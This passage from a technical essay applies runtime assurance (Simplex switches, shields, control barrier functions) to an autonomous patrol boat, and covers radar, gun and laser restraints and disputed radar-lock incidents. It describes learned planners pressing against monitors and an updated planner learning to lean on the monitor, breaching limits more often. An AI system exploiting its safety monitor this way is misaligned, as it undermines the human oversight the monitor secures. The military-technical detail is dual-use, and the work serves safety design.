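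The standard version is the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits it with formalising the combination of a high-performance controller and a verified fallback. On the patrol boat, each cycle would run as follows:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as full ahead towards the frigate.
2. The monitor calculates where the boat would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed.
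3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the boat within its limits from there.
4. If so, a switch passes the planner's command to the engine. If not, the switch passes the backup controller's command.

The third step is needed because a boat can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. A monitor that acted only once the limit was reached would be too late. Designers can work out the recoverable situations in advance and store them, which makes the check fast but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. This works better in changing surroundings, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

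The designers must also decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, and the gun could keep dropping and rising as a frigate moved along the edge of the range limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which seem the better choice for a gun mount. In these, the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met, for example that no foreign ship has been within range for five minutes.

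Shielding is runtime assurance for planners that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a method that automatically builds the monitor, called a shield, from a rule in temporal logic, the notation of the gun formula. The shield can operate during and after training. When the learner picks an action that would break the rule, the shield substitutes another. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shield replaces the network's output with an order to turn right. The shield depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs, and it improved learning in most of the 2017 experiments. It needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Designers can write such a model for a gun mount from the geometry, but they would have to define a "simulated attack" before they could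 write one for it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a similar gate in 2007. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, would sit between a combat robot's planning software and its weapons. The planner would propose an attack, and the governor would block it if the laws of war forbade it or if no rule of engagement required it. Critics doubted that a robot could reliably determine facts the governor needed, such as whether a person was a civilian. Encounter restraints avoid most of that difficulty because they depend on angles and distances, which are much easier to determine. But a governor that checked only attacks would not help the frigate's captain, because the patrol boat could keep aiming at the bridge without proposing to fire.

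### A barrier for the boat

A control barrier function condenses the vehicle's situation into one number, h, which is zero or more as long as the vehicle can still keep its limit. Suppose the patrol boat must stay at least 500 metres from any foreign warship. (The figure is only for illustration.) It is heading straight for a stationary frigate at 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. The barrier is

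h = d − d_min − v²/2a

where d is the distance to the frigate, d_min is the 500-metre limit, v is the boat's speed and a is its braking rate. The last term is the stopping distance, here 15² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 225 metres. At 1,000 metres from the frigate, h is 275. At 725 metres it is zero, and the boat must already be braking as hard as it can. If the software checked only the distance, the boat would start to brake at 500 metres and come to rest 275 metres from the frigate. Hobbs and colleagues use the same barrier, in simplified units, for their car and wall.

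The rate at which h changes shows why zero is the last safe moment. If u is the boat's acceleration, with braking as a negative number, then

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a)

At constant speed, u is zero and h falls by 15 metres every second. Under full braking, u/a is −1, so the bracket is zero and h stays the same, because the stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate. A boat that starts full braking at h = 0 therefore stops at 500 metres.

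A barrier filter intervenes before that point. It lets h fall only in proportion to the amount left, so that dh/dt must be at least −γh, where γ is a constant that the designers choose. Putting the two expressions together gives a ceiling on acceleration:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows the ceiling for a boat still travelling at 15 metres per second, with γ at 0.1 per second.

| Distance to the frigate | h | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
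|---|---|---|
| 1,025 m | 300 m | +0.5 m/s² |
| 875 m | 150 m | 0 (the boat may hold its speed) |
| 800 m | 75 m | −0.25 m/s² (half braking) |
| 725 m | 0 m | −0.5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's proposal, so the boat starts slowing gradually at 875 metres. Under a Simplex switch, it would keep its speed until just before 725 metres and then brake fully. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. Both designs enforce the limit, so the choice depends on how much freedom the planner needs and how the boat's braking would look to the frigate's crew. The same arithmetic applies to a gun mount, with angles and turning rates in place of distances and speeds.

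### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation proves that the boat stays more than 500 metres from the other ship if its sensors are accurate, its motion matches the model, a safe action is always available, and the other ship moves no faster than the designers assumed. An error in any of these assumptions reduces that distance.

A radar that overstates the range by 50 metres lets the boat stop 450 metres from the frigate. If the radar misses the frigate entirely, there is no h to compute. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) deals with this problem for uncrewed boats.

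The motion model includes the boat's braking rate, which a full load or a following sea might reduce to 0.4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance would then grow from 225 to 281 metres. If the engine takes two seconds to respond, the boat travels another 30 metres before it begins to slow.

Braking is a convenient safe action for a boat, which can usually stop. An aeroplane needs a backup that keeps it moving, such as the circular holding patterns that Hobbs and colleagues mention. *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (2026) applies a barrier designed for a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that always moves forwards and has a minimum turning radius, to a boat on hydrofoils. Because the modelled vehicle cannot stop, it has to steer clear, and the barrier must leave room for the turn. Stopping is not always safe even for an ordinary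 boat, for instance in a shipping lane.

The most awkward assumption concerns the frigate's own movement. If the frigate steams towards the boat at 10 metres per second, it covers 300 metres in the 30 seconds that the boat needs to stop, so the boat needs 525 metres of room instead of 225. The frigate can then keep coming, and no software can guarantee a minimum distance from a faster ship whose captain wants to get closer. A navy can promise only that its own boat will not close the distance. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) extends barriers to mixed fleets of uncrewed vessels, but a fleet's owner knows how each of its own boats can move and does not have the same knowledge of another navy's frigate.

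Hobbs and colleagues give each error a maximum size and require the barrier to hold in the worst case. With all the errors above at once, the boat takes 39.5 seconds to stop, and the frigate covers 395 metres in that time. Adding the longer stopping distance, the engine delay and the radar error brings the room the boat needs to about 756 metres, more than three times the original 225. The boat would have to start braking about 1,256 metres from the frigate. This caution is a drawback in narrow waters, but a guarantee that assumes perfect conditions will fail at sea.

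### Evidence from aircraft and boats

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on crewed fighters since autumn 2014, when it began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

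Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions last among their priorities, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order mattered because the pilot can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead others to do so. In a 1995 study to find out what counted as needless, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began within the last 1.5 seconds in which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for encounter restraints would have, because the ground stays where the map shows it and does not react to the aircraft.

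The best-known test of learned planners in a real fighter used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US defence research agency DARPA, announced that the agency's air-combat algorithms had first flown the aircraft in early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 flights up to September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) says the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots could disconnect the agent independently but never had to during the dogfights.

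In an unattributed summary box, the magazine Flying states that the agent kept to all the training rules, including those on how close aircraft may come in practice combat. Without a named source, the claim deserves some caution. The unused switch is better evidence, but it shows only that no pilot felt the need to intervene. Kohler does not say how often an agent came close to a limit or how often the aircraft's automatic safeguards acted. The flights show that learned software can fly close to another aircraft under independent supervision. A navy can learn less from them about a boat with nobody aboard, where the last safeguard would have to be a machine.

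In a later test of the safeguard itself, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a barrier-based filter on the same aircraft, the X-62A, in September 2024 while a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. As the aircraft neared a limit, the filter gradually shifted weight from the pilot's commands to those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft never crossed its altitude limits or the boundary of its permitted airspace, but it did exceed its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The researchers had limited the commanded g-force instead of the measured g-force, and the real controls behaved less simply than their model. A heavy gun mount could overshoot in the same way, so the gun rule should use the measured angle and leave a margin.

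The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because the researchers had chosen to leave him some control there. They have not yet flight-tested the filter for avoiding other aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance and geofencing, with a neural network controlling the aircraft, but in simulation.

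ASTM F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, follows the Simplex layout, though its second edition also allows other kinds of filter. The standard allows several recovery functions side by side, such as one for avoiding other aircraft, one for the ground and one for no-fly zones, and an encounter restraint could be another. But two functions may require opposite actions at once, and Hobbs and colleagues call the best design for several recoveries an open research question. One experimental system responds to the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, and may cross a no-fly boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

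*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Saab Gripen E in air-combat tests against a piloted Gripen. It expects most uncrewed combat aircraft to fly as wingmen under human direction, but warns that faster combat may make the human seem like a bottleneck. A commander who cannot review each manoeuvre has to rely on limits enforced aboard the aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expects the lessons of the dogfights to inform DARPA's next project, in which several agents will fight with incomplete information. A monitor's assumptions about sensing are hardest to meet under those conditions.

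None of this work tested a restraint on threatening signals. The limits tested, on altitude, g-force, airspace boundaries and collisions, all concern physical safety, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* finds the same emphasis in earlier work on runtime filters. The mechanism should transfer to any restraint that engineers can express as a measurable condition, since the switch works the same way for a gun angle as for an altitude, but this is an inference that still needs to be tested on a boat.

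### Testing the monitor

A monitor that overrules the planner becomes safety-critical itself, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Adding more monitors would raise the same question about each one, so designers keep the monitor and its backup simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, which they cannot do with a large neural network.

Engineers can analyse the system one part at a time. The radar supplier guarantees that positions are within 50 metres of the truth. The monitor's designers assume that accuracy and prove that the monitor will react in time. The engine's designers assume a timely reaction and prove that the boat will stop. If each part's guarantee matches the next part's assumption, the proofs together show that the whole system works. The method also shows which proof is affected when a guarantee fails. If the radar turns out to be wrong by 80 metres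 in rain, for example, the monitor's proof no longer applies.

Engineers then have to try to make the limit fail. A good planner rarely comes near it, so months of uneventful patrols are little test of the monitor. Engineers learn more by replacing the planner with a program that always gives the worst possible command. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a controller that accelerated constantly towards the obstacle, and the pilot of the X-62A did the same job by hand. For the patrol boat, the test program would keep turning the gun towards the nearest ship, from every bearing and at every speed the mount can reach.

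The engineers should also test how the gun monitor responds to faults. They should cut the radar feed, freeze it so that it repeats old data, shift the bearings by a few degrees, and jam the relay. The monitor may need to respond differently from Auto GCAS on an aircraft. Auto GCAS disables itself if a system that supports it fails, because a mistaken manoeuvre could kill the pilot. If the gun monitor disabled itself, the planner could aim the gun without restriction, so the monitor should raise the barrel and hold it there.

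The trials should yield two error rates: how often the monitor misses a breach and how often it intervenes needlessly. How many needless interventions a navy can accept depends on the harm each one does. Raising the gun needlessly leaves the boat without camera pictures for a few minutes, whereas stopping needlessly in a busy strait could cause a collision. A navy could therefore set the gun monitor, but not the speed monitor, to react to the slightest doubt.

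Trials alone cannot show that breaches are very rare. If a boat completes 1,000 hours without one, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 20 boats, each at sea for 5,000 hours a year, could still commit up to about 300 breaches a year. Commercial aviation standards require the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which nobody could show through test flights. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the analysis, and the trials mainly check that its assumptions are true.

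Sources disagree about how long verification results remain valid as software is updated. Hobbs and colleagues say one of the main advantages of runtime assurance is that engineers can change the planner without verifying the monitor again. The X-62A programme relied on something similar. Its team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting new agents fly within hours of an update.

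The claim is correct for the proof, which does not refer to the planner, but it is less convincing for the evidence behind the proof's assumptions. Suppose the monitor misses one in 10,000 attempts to aim at a ship. If the old planner makes one attempt a day, a boat will break the rule about once every 27 years. If an updated planner makes 200 attempts a day because it has learned to rely on the monitor to stop it, the boat will break the rule about once every 50 days, even though the monitor has not changed. An update can also alter the vision software that classifies ships, delay the data by half a second, or come with a heavier gun that takes longer to stop.

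A navy can limit the extra work by keeping the monitor's software and computer separate from the planner's, so that planner updates cannot change them. It should still repeat the attack and fault tests after every update and compare how often the monitor intervenes before and after. A sharp rise in interventions is a reason to withdraw the new planner, even if the gun never pointed at anyone.

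## Restricting weapon aiming, fire-control radar and lasers

A lookout on a frigate can see where a patrol boat's gun points, but the frigate needs a receiver to detect the boat's radar beam, and its crew then has to interpret the signal. Engineers who want to limit the boat's radar therefore have to start from what the frigate's receiver picks up.

### Recognising a tracking radar

A traditional search radar rotates, sweeping its beam around the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the beam is 2° wide, the antenna turns once every four seconds, and the radar sends 500 pulses per second. In each turn the beam is on the frigate for about 22 milliseconds, so the frigate's receiver picks up about eleven pulses and then nothing for almost four seconds. A fire-control radar keeps its beam on the frigate, so the receiver picks up all 500 pulses every second.

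Dwell time is how long a radar beam rests on a target, and a long dwell is the main sign of tracking. A radar warning receiver also measures the frequency, strength and spacing of the pulses, compares them with a library of known radars, and alerts the crew with a tone or a symbol on a screen. In *MOD’s final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019), Japan's Ministry of Defense contrasted the periodic signals of a search radar with the continuous, intense signals of a fire-control radar. The ministry also released sound recordings of both.

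A receiver can show a radar's type and direction, but not why it is transmitting. Even identifying the radar can take time. When Japan accused Chinese frigates of using fire-control radar in 2013, its officials delayed the announcement to authenticate the signals, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Naval Ships Accused of Using Radar on Japanese Destroyer*. A captain who hears the warning tone has to decide what to do long before that analysis is finished.

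### One antenna for several jobs

Many modern radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning. Each has a flat panel of small transmitters and aims its beam by adjusting the timing of each transmitter's signal. Warships typically carry four such panels, and the newest designs can form hundreds of beams at once, as Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *How drones and hypersonic missiles are shaping naval radar design*. The US Navy's SPY-6 can track hundreds of targets at the same time, according to BGR's *How Modern Navy Radars Track So Many Threats At Once*.

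Fighters have little room for a second radar, so one radar usually both searches and directs weapons. Naval News, in *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025), adds that modern radars can switch from searching to fire-control tracking when they designate a target, without the pilot selecting the new mode.

An electronically steered beam also doesn't have to revisit every area at the same interval. Scheduling software divides the radar's time, and it may check an empty patch of sea every ten seconds and the frigate several times a second. Many settings lie between ordinary search and steady tracking, and moving towards tracking gives a planner a more accurate position. If one look fixes the frigate's position to within 40 metres, averaging 16 looks reduces the random error to about 10 metres, because averaging divides random error by the square root of the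 number of looks.

| Looks in four seconds | Position error | Share of time the beam rests on the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 0.6% |
| 16 | 10 m | 9% |
| 64 | 5 m | 36% |

A planner that benefits from accurate positions could therefore point the beam at the frigate a third of the time, and the frigate's receiver might register a fire-control radar lock.

The frigate's receiver can also miss fire-control tracking. Some radars spread their energy over time and frequency so receivers can barely detect them. Such a radar might track the frigate accurately enough for a missile shot while the receiver showed an ordinary search or nothing at all.

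CUES advises against aiming fire-control radars "in the direction of" others, which is also hard to apply to these radars. A fixed panel always faces everything in its quarter of the horizon, so the rule only makes sense if it refers to the beam and what it is doing.

### Five disputed encounters

Japan alleges that on 30 January 2013 a Chinese frigate held its fire-control radar on the destroyer *Yudachi* in the East China Sea, near islands that both countries claim. Japan also reported a similar incident involving a naval helicopter earlier that month. Smith recounts in *Who's in Charge?* that Beijing said little at first, which led many to suspect that the commander had acted without authority. On 8 February China's defence ministry denied that either Chinese ship had used its fire-control radar.

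Later that year, unnamed senior Chinese officers gave the news agency Kyodo a different account, which the South China Morning Post reported in *China military officials admit radar lock on Japanese ship, says report*. They said the ships were three kilometres apart and that the frigate's commander made an "emergency decision" under the Chinese rules of engagement, without asking fleet command or naval headquarters.

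On 20 December 2018, a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft was photographing a South Korean destroyer in the Sea of Japan. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019), the destroyer's STIR-180 fire-control radar illuminated the aircraft several times, and did so continuously for a certain period. The ministry based this conclusion on the frequency, intensity and waveform of the signals. The crew could see that the ship's gun was not pointing at them. According to *Japan Shares Video of South Korean Ship Allegedly Locking Radar on Plane*, they radioed that "your FC antenna is directed at us" and asked why, but got no answer.

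South Korea denied that the ship had used its fire-control radar. Officials said the ship was using a different radar, the MW-08, to look for a drifting North Korean boat, as Park reports in *S. Korea's defense ministry reiterate fire-control radar was never used*. They said the crew had watched the low-flying aircraft through an optical camera "attached to the radar", which sent out no radio waves. Defense News (2018) reports that the ministry only later acknowledged using the camera, and describes its purpose as finding the boat. Japan twice proposed comparing its recordings with the destroyer's radar data, and South Korea refused. The Diplomat (2019) reports that a South Korean spokesperson dismissed the recordings as "just mechanical sounds".

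If the camera was attached to the fire-control antenna, as the Japanese crew's radio call suggests, the South Korean crew would have aimed the antenna at the P-1 by pointing the camera at it. South Korea's explanation would then be a problem under CUES, because the code's wording covers aiming and does not mention transmitting.

On 17 February 2020, the crew of the Philippine corvette *Conrado Yap* saw a Chinese corvette's gun control director pointing at them in the Spratly Islands, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative. A gun control director tracks a target and calculates where the guns should point. The Philippine ship had no equipment to confirm the sighting electronically, but the Philippine military said that visual identification confirmed hostile intent and that such a director can ready the main guns in under a second (Rappler, 2020). The Philippine defence secretary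 contradicted the military's statement, according to the fact-checking group Vera Files.

According to Japan, J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* illuminated Japanese F-15s with radar south-east of Okinawa on 6 December 2025. Naval News gives the times as 16:32 to 16:35 for one F-15 and 18:37 to 19:08 for another. China did not deny using radar. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs described search radar as normal in carrier flight training and blamed Japanese jets for entering the training area (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2025*).

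The two governments also disagree about the warning. According to CGTN's *China denounces Japan for hyping up regular military training* (2025), China's defence ministry said that one of its destroyers had notified a Japanese destroyer twice, the second time saying that training would start at 3 p.m. and last about six hours. In *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Defense acknowledged a short message that training was about to begin, but said that the message did not specify the airspace and that China had issued no formal notice to aircraft. The ministry added that the F-15s had not used their own radars on the Chinese jets.

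Much of the dispute is about the word "intermittent". A sweeping search radar illuminates any one aircraft only intermittently, so Japan's description seems to fit China's explanation. But *Japan Rejects China's Claim on Radar Use* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary argued that nobody operates a safety search intermittently, because doing so could trigger an incident. He may have meant that the radar illuminated the F-15s in separate bursts, with longer gaps than an ordinary sweep leaves. Japan has not said which mode the J-15s used, probably because it wanted to conceal what its receivers can detect, analysts told Naval News.

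The F-15 pilots had little information besides the radar signal, since Japan says they stayed beyond visual range. Japan's Ministry of Defense said in *Remarks by Defense Minister against China’s Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025) that a pilot who detects a fighter's radar "cannot clearly discern its intended purpose".

In the most recent of the five encounters, on 7 March 2026, a Chinese corvette directed its fire-control radar at the Philippine frigate *Miguel Malvar* near Sabina Shoal, according to the Philippine Navy. The frigate challenged the corvette by radio, and the corvette switched the radar off. Defense News reported that the head of the Philippine armed forces compared the act to aiming a firearm at a person. Neither that report nor the one in The Filipino Times includes a Chinese reply, so this account comes only from the Philippine side.

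### Signs of a deliberate act

If Kyodo's sources told the truth, the 2013 incident looks deliberate, although the decision was the commander's own. In 2026, someone on the Chinese corvette was evidently paying attention, because the radar was switched off after the radio call. The person who switched it on may have been following orders, acting alone or being careless.

The 2018 incident is the most likely to have been an accident. The crew was busy with a rescue and had not pointed the gun, and an operator using the camera could have switched on the transmitter beside it by mistake. But Japan reports several illuminations, which one mistake would not easily explain, and South Korea denies that there was any emission. In the 2020 incident, the gun director might also have served as a telescope, since many gun directors carry cameras.

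How to interpret the December 2025 illumination depends on the radar mode, which has not been disclosed. If the J-15s were searching, the illumination was probably routine. If they had locked on, most observers would infer that the pilots did so deliberately, because half an hour is too long for an accident.

That inference would fail with an uncrewed aircraft. Planning software tasked with tracking approaching fighters accurately would illuminate them for half an hour without accounting for how their crews might interpret it. It would also ignore a radio challenge like the *Miguel Malvar*'s unless someone had programmed a response. Persisting and ignoring a warning usually suggest that a person is acting deliberately, but software can do both when nobody has ordered it to.

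### Limits for a radar

Engineers can restrict the patrol boat's radar in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Limit | Cost in tracking quality | Cost in reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| The radar accepts only listed search and navigation modes | Coarser positions and fewer updates | A fraction of a second to change mode, once somebody permits it |
| A cap on dwell time | Small for ships, large for manoeuvring aircraft | The radar notices a sudden turn later, by up to the gap between looks |
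| No tracking beams towards foreign units | Coarse tracks of everything in those directions | A threat from behind a foreign ship gets no precise track until somebody lifts the limit |
| A person must approve tracking and guidance | None after approval | The person's decision time, plus any delay on the radio link |

The list of permitted modes is the simplest limit and should come first. It depends only on the boat's own state, so it holds even if the boat fails to detect the frigate or misclassifies it as friendly. The radar should block every mode not on the list, so that a mode added in a software update stays off until somebody approves it. Engineers should also disable any automatic shift into fire-control tracking.

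A mode's name guarantees little, however. The planner could keep the radar in "search" and still ask for 64 looks at the frigate every four seconds. A dwell limit closes this gap. For example, the radar might be free to point its beam in any one direction for at most 50 milliseconds in any four seconds:

D(β, t) ≤ 50 ms

where D is the total time that the beam has covered direction β in the four seconds before t. The cap has to apply to the total. If it applied only to each look, the radar could look for 49 milliseconds, pause for one, and look again.

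This cap also works without knowing who is nearby, because it applies to directions rather than ships. It allows two ordinary looks, so the boat would know the frigate's position to within about 28 metres instead of 5, which is accurate enough to avoid a collision. The cap does leave a small gap. A jet passing 300 metres away at 250 metres per second crosses a 2° beam's width in about 40 milliseconds, so a beam could follow it without covering any direction for too long. The list of permitted modes therefore has to stay in force too.

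The loss of tracking accuracy is greater for aircraft because they can turn sharply between radar looks. A target that accelerates at a rate a during a gap of T seconds can end up about ½aT² from its predicted position. The table assumes an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared for a frigate and a turn at five times the acceleration of gravity for a fighter.

| Gap between looks | Frigate | Fighter |
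|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 m | 25 m |
| 2 seconds | 1 m | 100 m |
| 5 seconds | 6 m | 600 m |

Discussing radars that must follow fast, manoeuvring threats, Éric Marceau of the radar manufacturer Thales told Ruitenberg that after losing a target for five seconds, "we don't know if we'll be able to find it again". A dwell limit could therefore stop an air-defence vessel from doing its job, though it would hardly hinder a boat that watches ships.

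A cruder limit is to blank a sector around each foreign unit, so that the boat sends no tracking beams within, say, 5° of it. At ten miles the sector is about 1.75 miles wide, and the boat could not precisely track anything else inside it. The search beam should keep covering the sector, or the boat would lose sight of the frigate and could run into it. This limit also fails if the boat has not detected the foreign unit, so it works better as a supplement to the other limits than as a replacement.

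Under separate authority, the planner may search freely but needs an operator's approval to track a single target and a commander's approval to guide a weapon. On a ship like the South Korean destroyer, where the fire-control radar is a separate set, an interlock can cut its power. If one radar panel does all three jobs, there is no separate transmitter to cut off, so the limit has to be built into the radar's scheduling software. The navy then needs the manufacturer's help and has to trust its code.

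Waiting for approval can leave a ship too little time to defend itself. A missile detected 20 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in 67 seconds, so a 20-second approval leaves 47 seconds to respond. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 22 seconds, leaving about two after approval. The delay matters less for a boat armed only with a machine gun, which would be unlikely to stop such a missile.

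The monitor should check what the radar transmits as well as what the planner commands. A small receiver on the hull could do this for a simple radar, but a multi-beam panel would probably also have to supply its beam schedule. In a sea trial, the navy could sail a friendly ship carrying a warning receiver past the boat while a test program requests the most accurate track possible. If the receiver reports a lock-on, the limits are too loose. Other navies' receivers use different libraries and thresholds, so the boat should pass the trial with some margin.

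The boat could also gather more information about its surroundings without transmitting. The IRST21 is a passive infrared sensor that detects and tracks aircraft for US fighters, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Sensor systems for fighter jets gets Lockheed Martin $233 million U.S. Navy* (2025). A single infrared sensor measures direction well but not distance, and cloud and rain reduce its range. It emits no signal that could alarm anyone, but the manufacturer says its data can support long-range missile shots. A navy could thus obey every limit on emissions and still track a foreign aircraft closely enough to attack it, giving the pilot less warning than radar would.

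### Gun mounts and launchers

Armed boats like the one in the example already exist. In September 2026 the operator of a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 boat used its remotely controlled 12.7 mm machine gun to sink a Russian drone boat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026). This happened in wartime, but the same hardware could patrol in peacetime.

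Existing safety devices on gun mounts only partly do what an encounter restraint requires. A firing cut-out stops the gun from shooting in certain directions, but the barrel can still point there, so the patrol boat would be safer but look just as threatening. Training limits stop the mount from turning sideways past a set angle. They keep the barrel out of part of the horizon, but that part turns with the hull, so a gun confined to an arc over the stern still points at a frigate following the boat.

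Stowing the gun with its barrel locked at a steep angle avoids this problem, but engineers have to check the angle against aircraft as well as ships. At its closest in 2018, the P-1 was about 500 metres from the destroyer and 150 metres up, which put it roughly 17° above the horizon. A barrel locked at 60° would have pointed 43° above it. A helicopter almost overhead could still cross the line of the barrel, though its crew would probably recognise a stowed gun.

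A boat can still track targets with its gun stowed if it has another camera. How much stowing the gun slows the boat's reaction depends on the lock. If software can release the mount and it moves at 40° per second, the gun needs at most about four and a half seconds to turn and come down to any target. An attacking boat at 40 knots would cover about 90 metres in that time. If a sailor has to remove a steel pin by hand, an uncrewed boat cannot use its gun until it returns to port or another vessel comes alongside. The pin protects very strongly against unordered aiming, but a navy that expects its boats to defend themselves will not accept it.

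The angle limit should also apply to any gun director, because the guns follow it. CUES does not name directors, and a monitor that measured only the barrel would have allowed what the *Conrado Yap*'s crew reported in 2020.

Some missile launchers turn and tilt like guns, so the same limits suit them. Many warships instead use vertical launch cells, which are upright tubes in the deck. The missile leaves upwards and turns towards its target in flight, so the launcher looks the same whatever the target. Software can keep the hatches shut, but there is no launcher angle for it to check. On such a ship the fire-control radar may give the only warning before a launch, which makes the limits on radar more important. One-way attack drones have no launcher to restrain after take-off, because they are aimed by changing their heading.

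### When the camera points the gun

Remote weapon mounts often carry the camera beside the gun, as the patrol boat's does, so that the operator can see exactly where the shots will go. The gun rule stops such a mount from aiming at a ship, but it also stops the camera from viewing that ship, so the planner will keep turning the mount toward the rule's limit.

The remedy is to fit a separate camera on its own mount. Moving the gun then gives the planner no advantage, and the monitor rarely has to intervene.

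A ring of fixed cameras would be the simplest version, because no camera has to turn. Suppose there are eight cameras, each covering 45° with an image 4,000 pixels wide. At one mile, each pixel covers about 36 centimetres, so a 130-metre frigate is about 360 pixels long, which is probably enough to tell that it is a warship. At three miles, each pixel covers 1.1 metres, so a hull number three metres high is only about three pixels tall, too few to read.

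With a steerable camera that had a 2° field of view and the same number of pixels, each pixel would cover about five centimetres at three miles. In clear air, the number could be legible before the frigate came close enough for the gun rule to apply. The camera should look as little like a weapon as possible, because a lookout a mile away might mistake a dark tube on a swivelling mount for a gun barrel. It could, for instance, be housed in a white dome on a mast well away from the gun.

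A cheaper design keeps the camera and gun on one base but lets them tilt separately, so the camera can look level while the barrel stays at 60°. The base still turns towards the frigate, which some lookouts may find unsettling, and the barrel needs only about a second and a half to come down. A navy could test this design with real lookouts before deciding whether to pay for a second mount.

Separating the camera from the gun makes shooting slightly harder. If they are three metres apart, their directions to a target 500 metres away can differ by about a third of a degree. Software can correct this if it knows the distance to the target, but a flexing hull adds errors that are harder to predict. The gun's own camera can make the final correction after an authorised person has released the mount, which slightly delays the boat's fire in a fight but does not affect its patrols.

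The same remedy applies to fire-control radars. If the South Korean account of the 2018 incident is right, a camera on a separate mount would have let the destroyer's crew watch the aircraft without pointing the radar antenna at it.

### Locking out lasers

Defense News lists pointing lasers among the methods Chinese ships have used to block Philippine resupply missions. In probably the best-known case, in February 2023, the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coastguard ship of shining a green laser at its vessel *Malapascua* and temporarily blinding some of the crew. China's foreign ministry replied that the Chinese crew had used a handheld laser speed detector and a green light pointer to measure distance and speed and to signal. CUES did not apply because both ships belonged to coastguards.

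The person holding the device must have pointed it deliberately, but the two sides disagree about why. An autonomous planner could use a laser rangefinder for the reason China gave, because a more precise distance improves the tactical picture. It would have no information that someone was looking into the beam.

Some shipboard lasers have several functions. According to Osborn's *How a U.S. Navy Flight IIA Destroyer Destroyed an Iranian Ship*, the US Navy's HELIOS laser can destroy drones, and its full name includes the words "dazzler" and "surveillance". If its surveillance optics turn with the laser, pointing them at something also aims the laser at it, even when the laser is off.

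Lasers need only an interlock that cuts the power to every emitter until an authorised person restores it. If a device combines a laser with a camera, the two need separate power supplies so that the camera keeps working. If they share a mount, the angle limit for guns should apply to that mount too.

A navy might want to exempt low-power rangefinders that cannot damage eyes, and CUES would allow this. But gunners also use rangefinders just before firing, so a ship with a laser warning receiver could interpret the pulse as preparation to fire. The exemption would gain the boat little, since its radar already measures distance well enough for navigation. The first burst from the boat's gun would probably be less accurate with the rangefinder locked off, but restoring power takes a fraction of a second after approval, so the navy can leave the rangefinder off until it authorises the gun.

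## Restricting simulated attacks, aerobatics and unsafe intercepts

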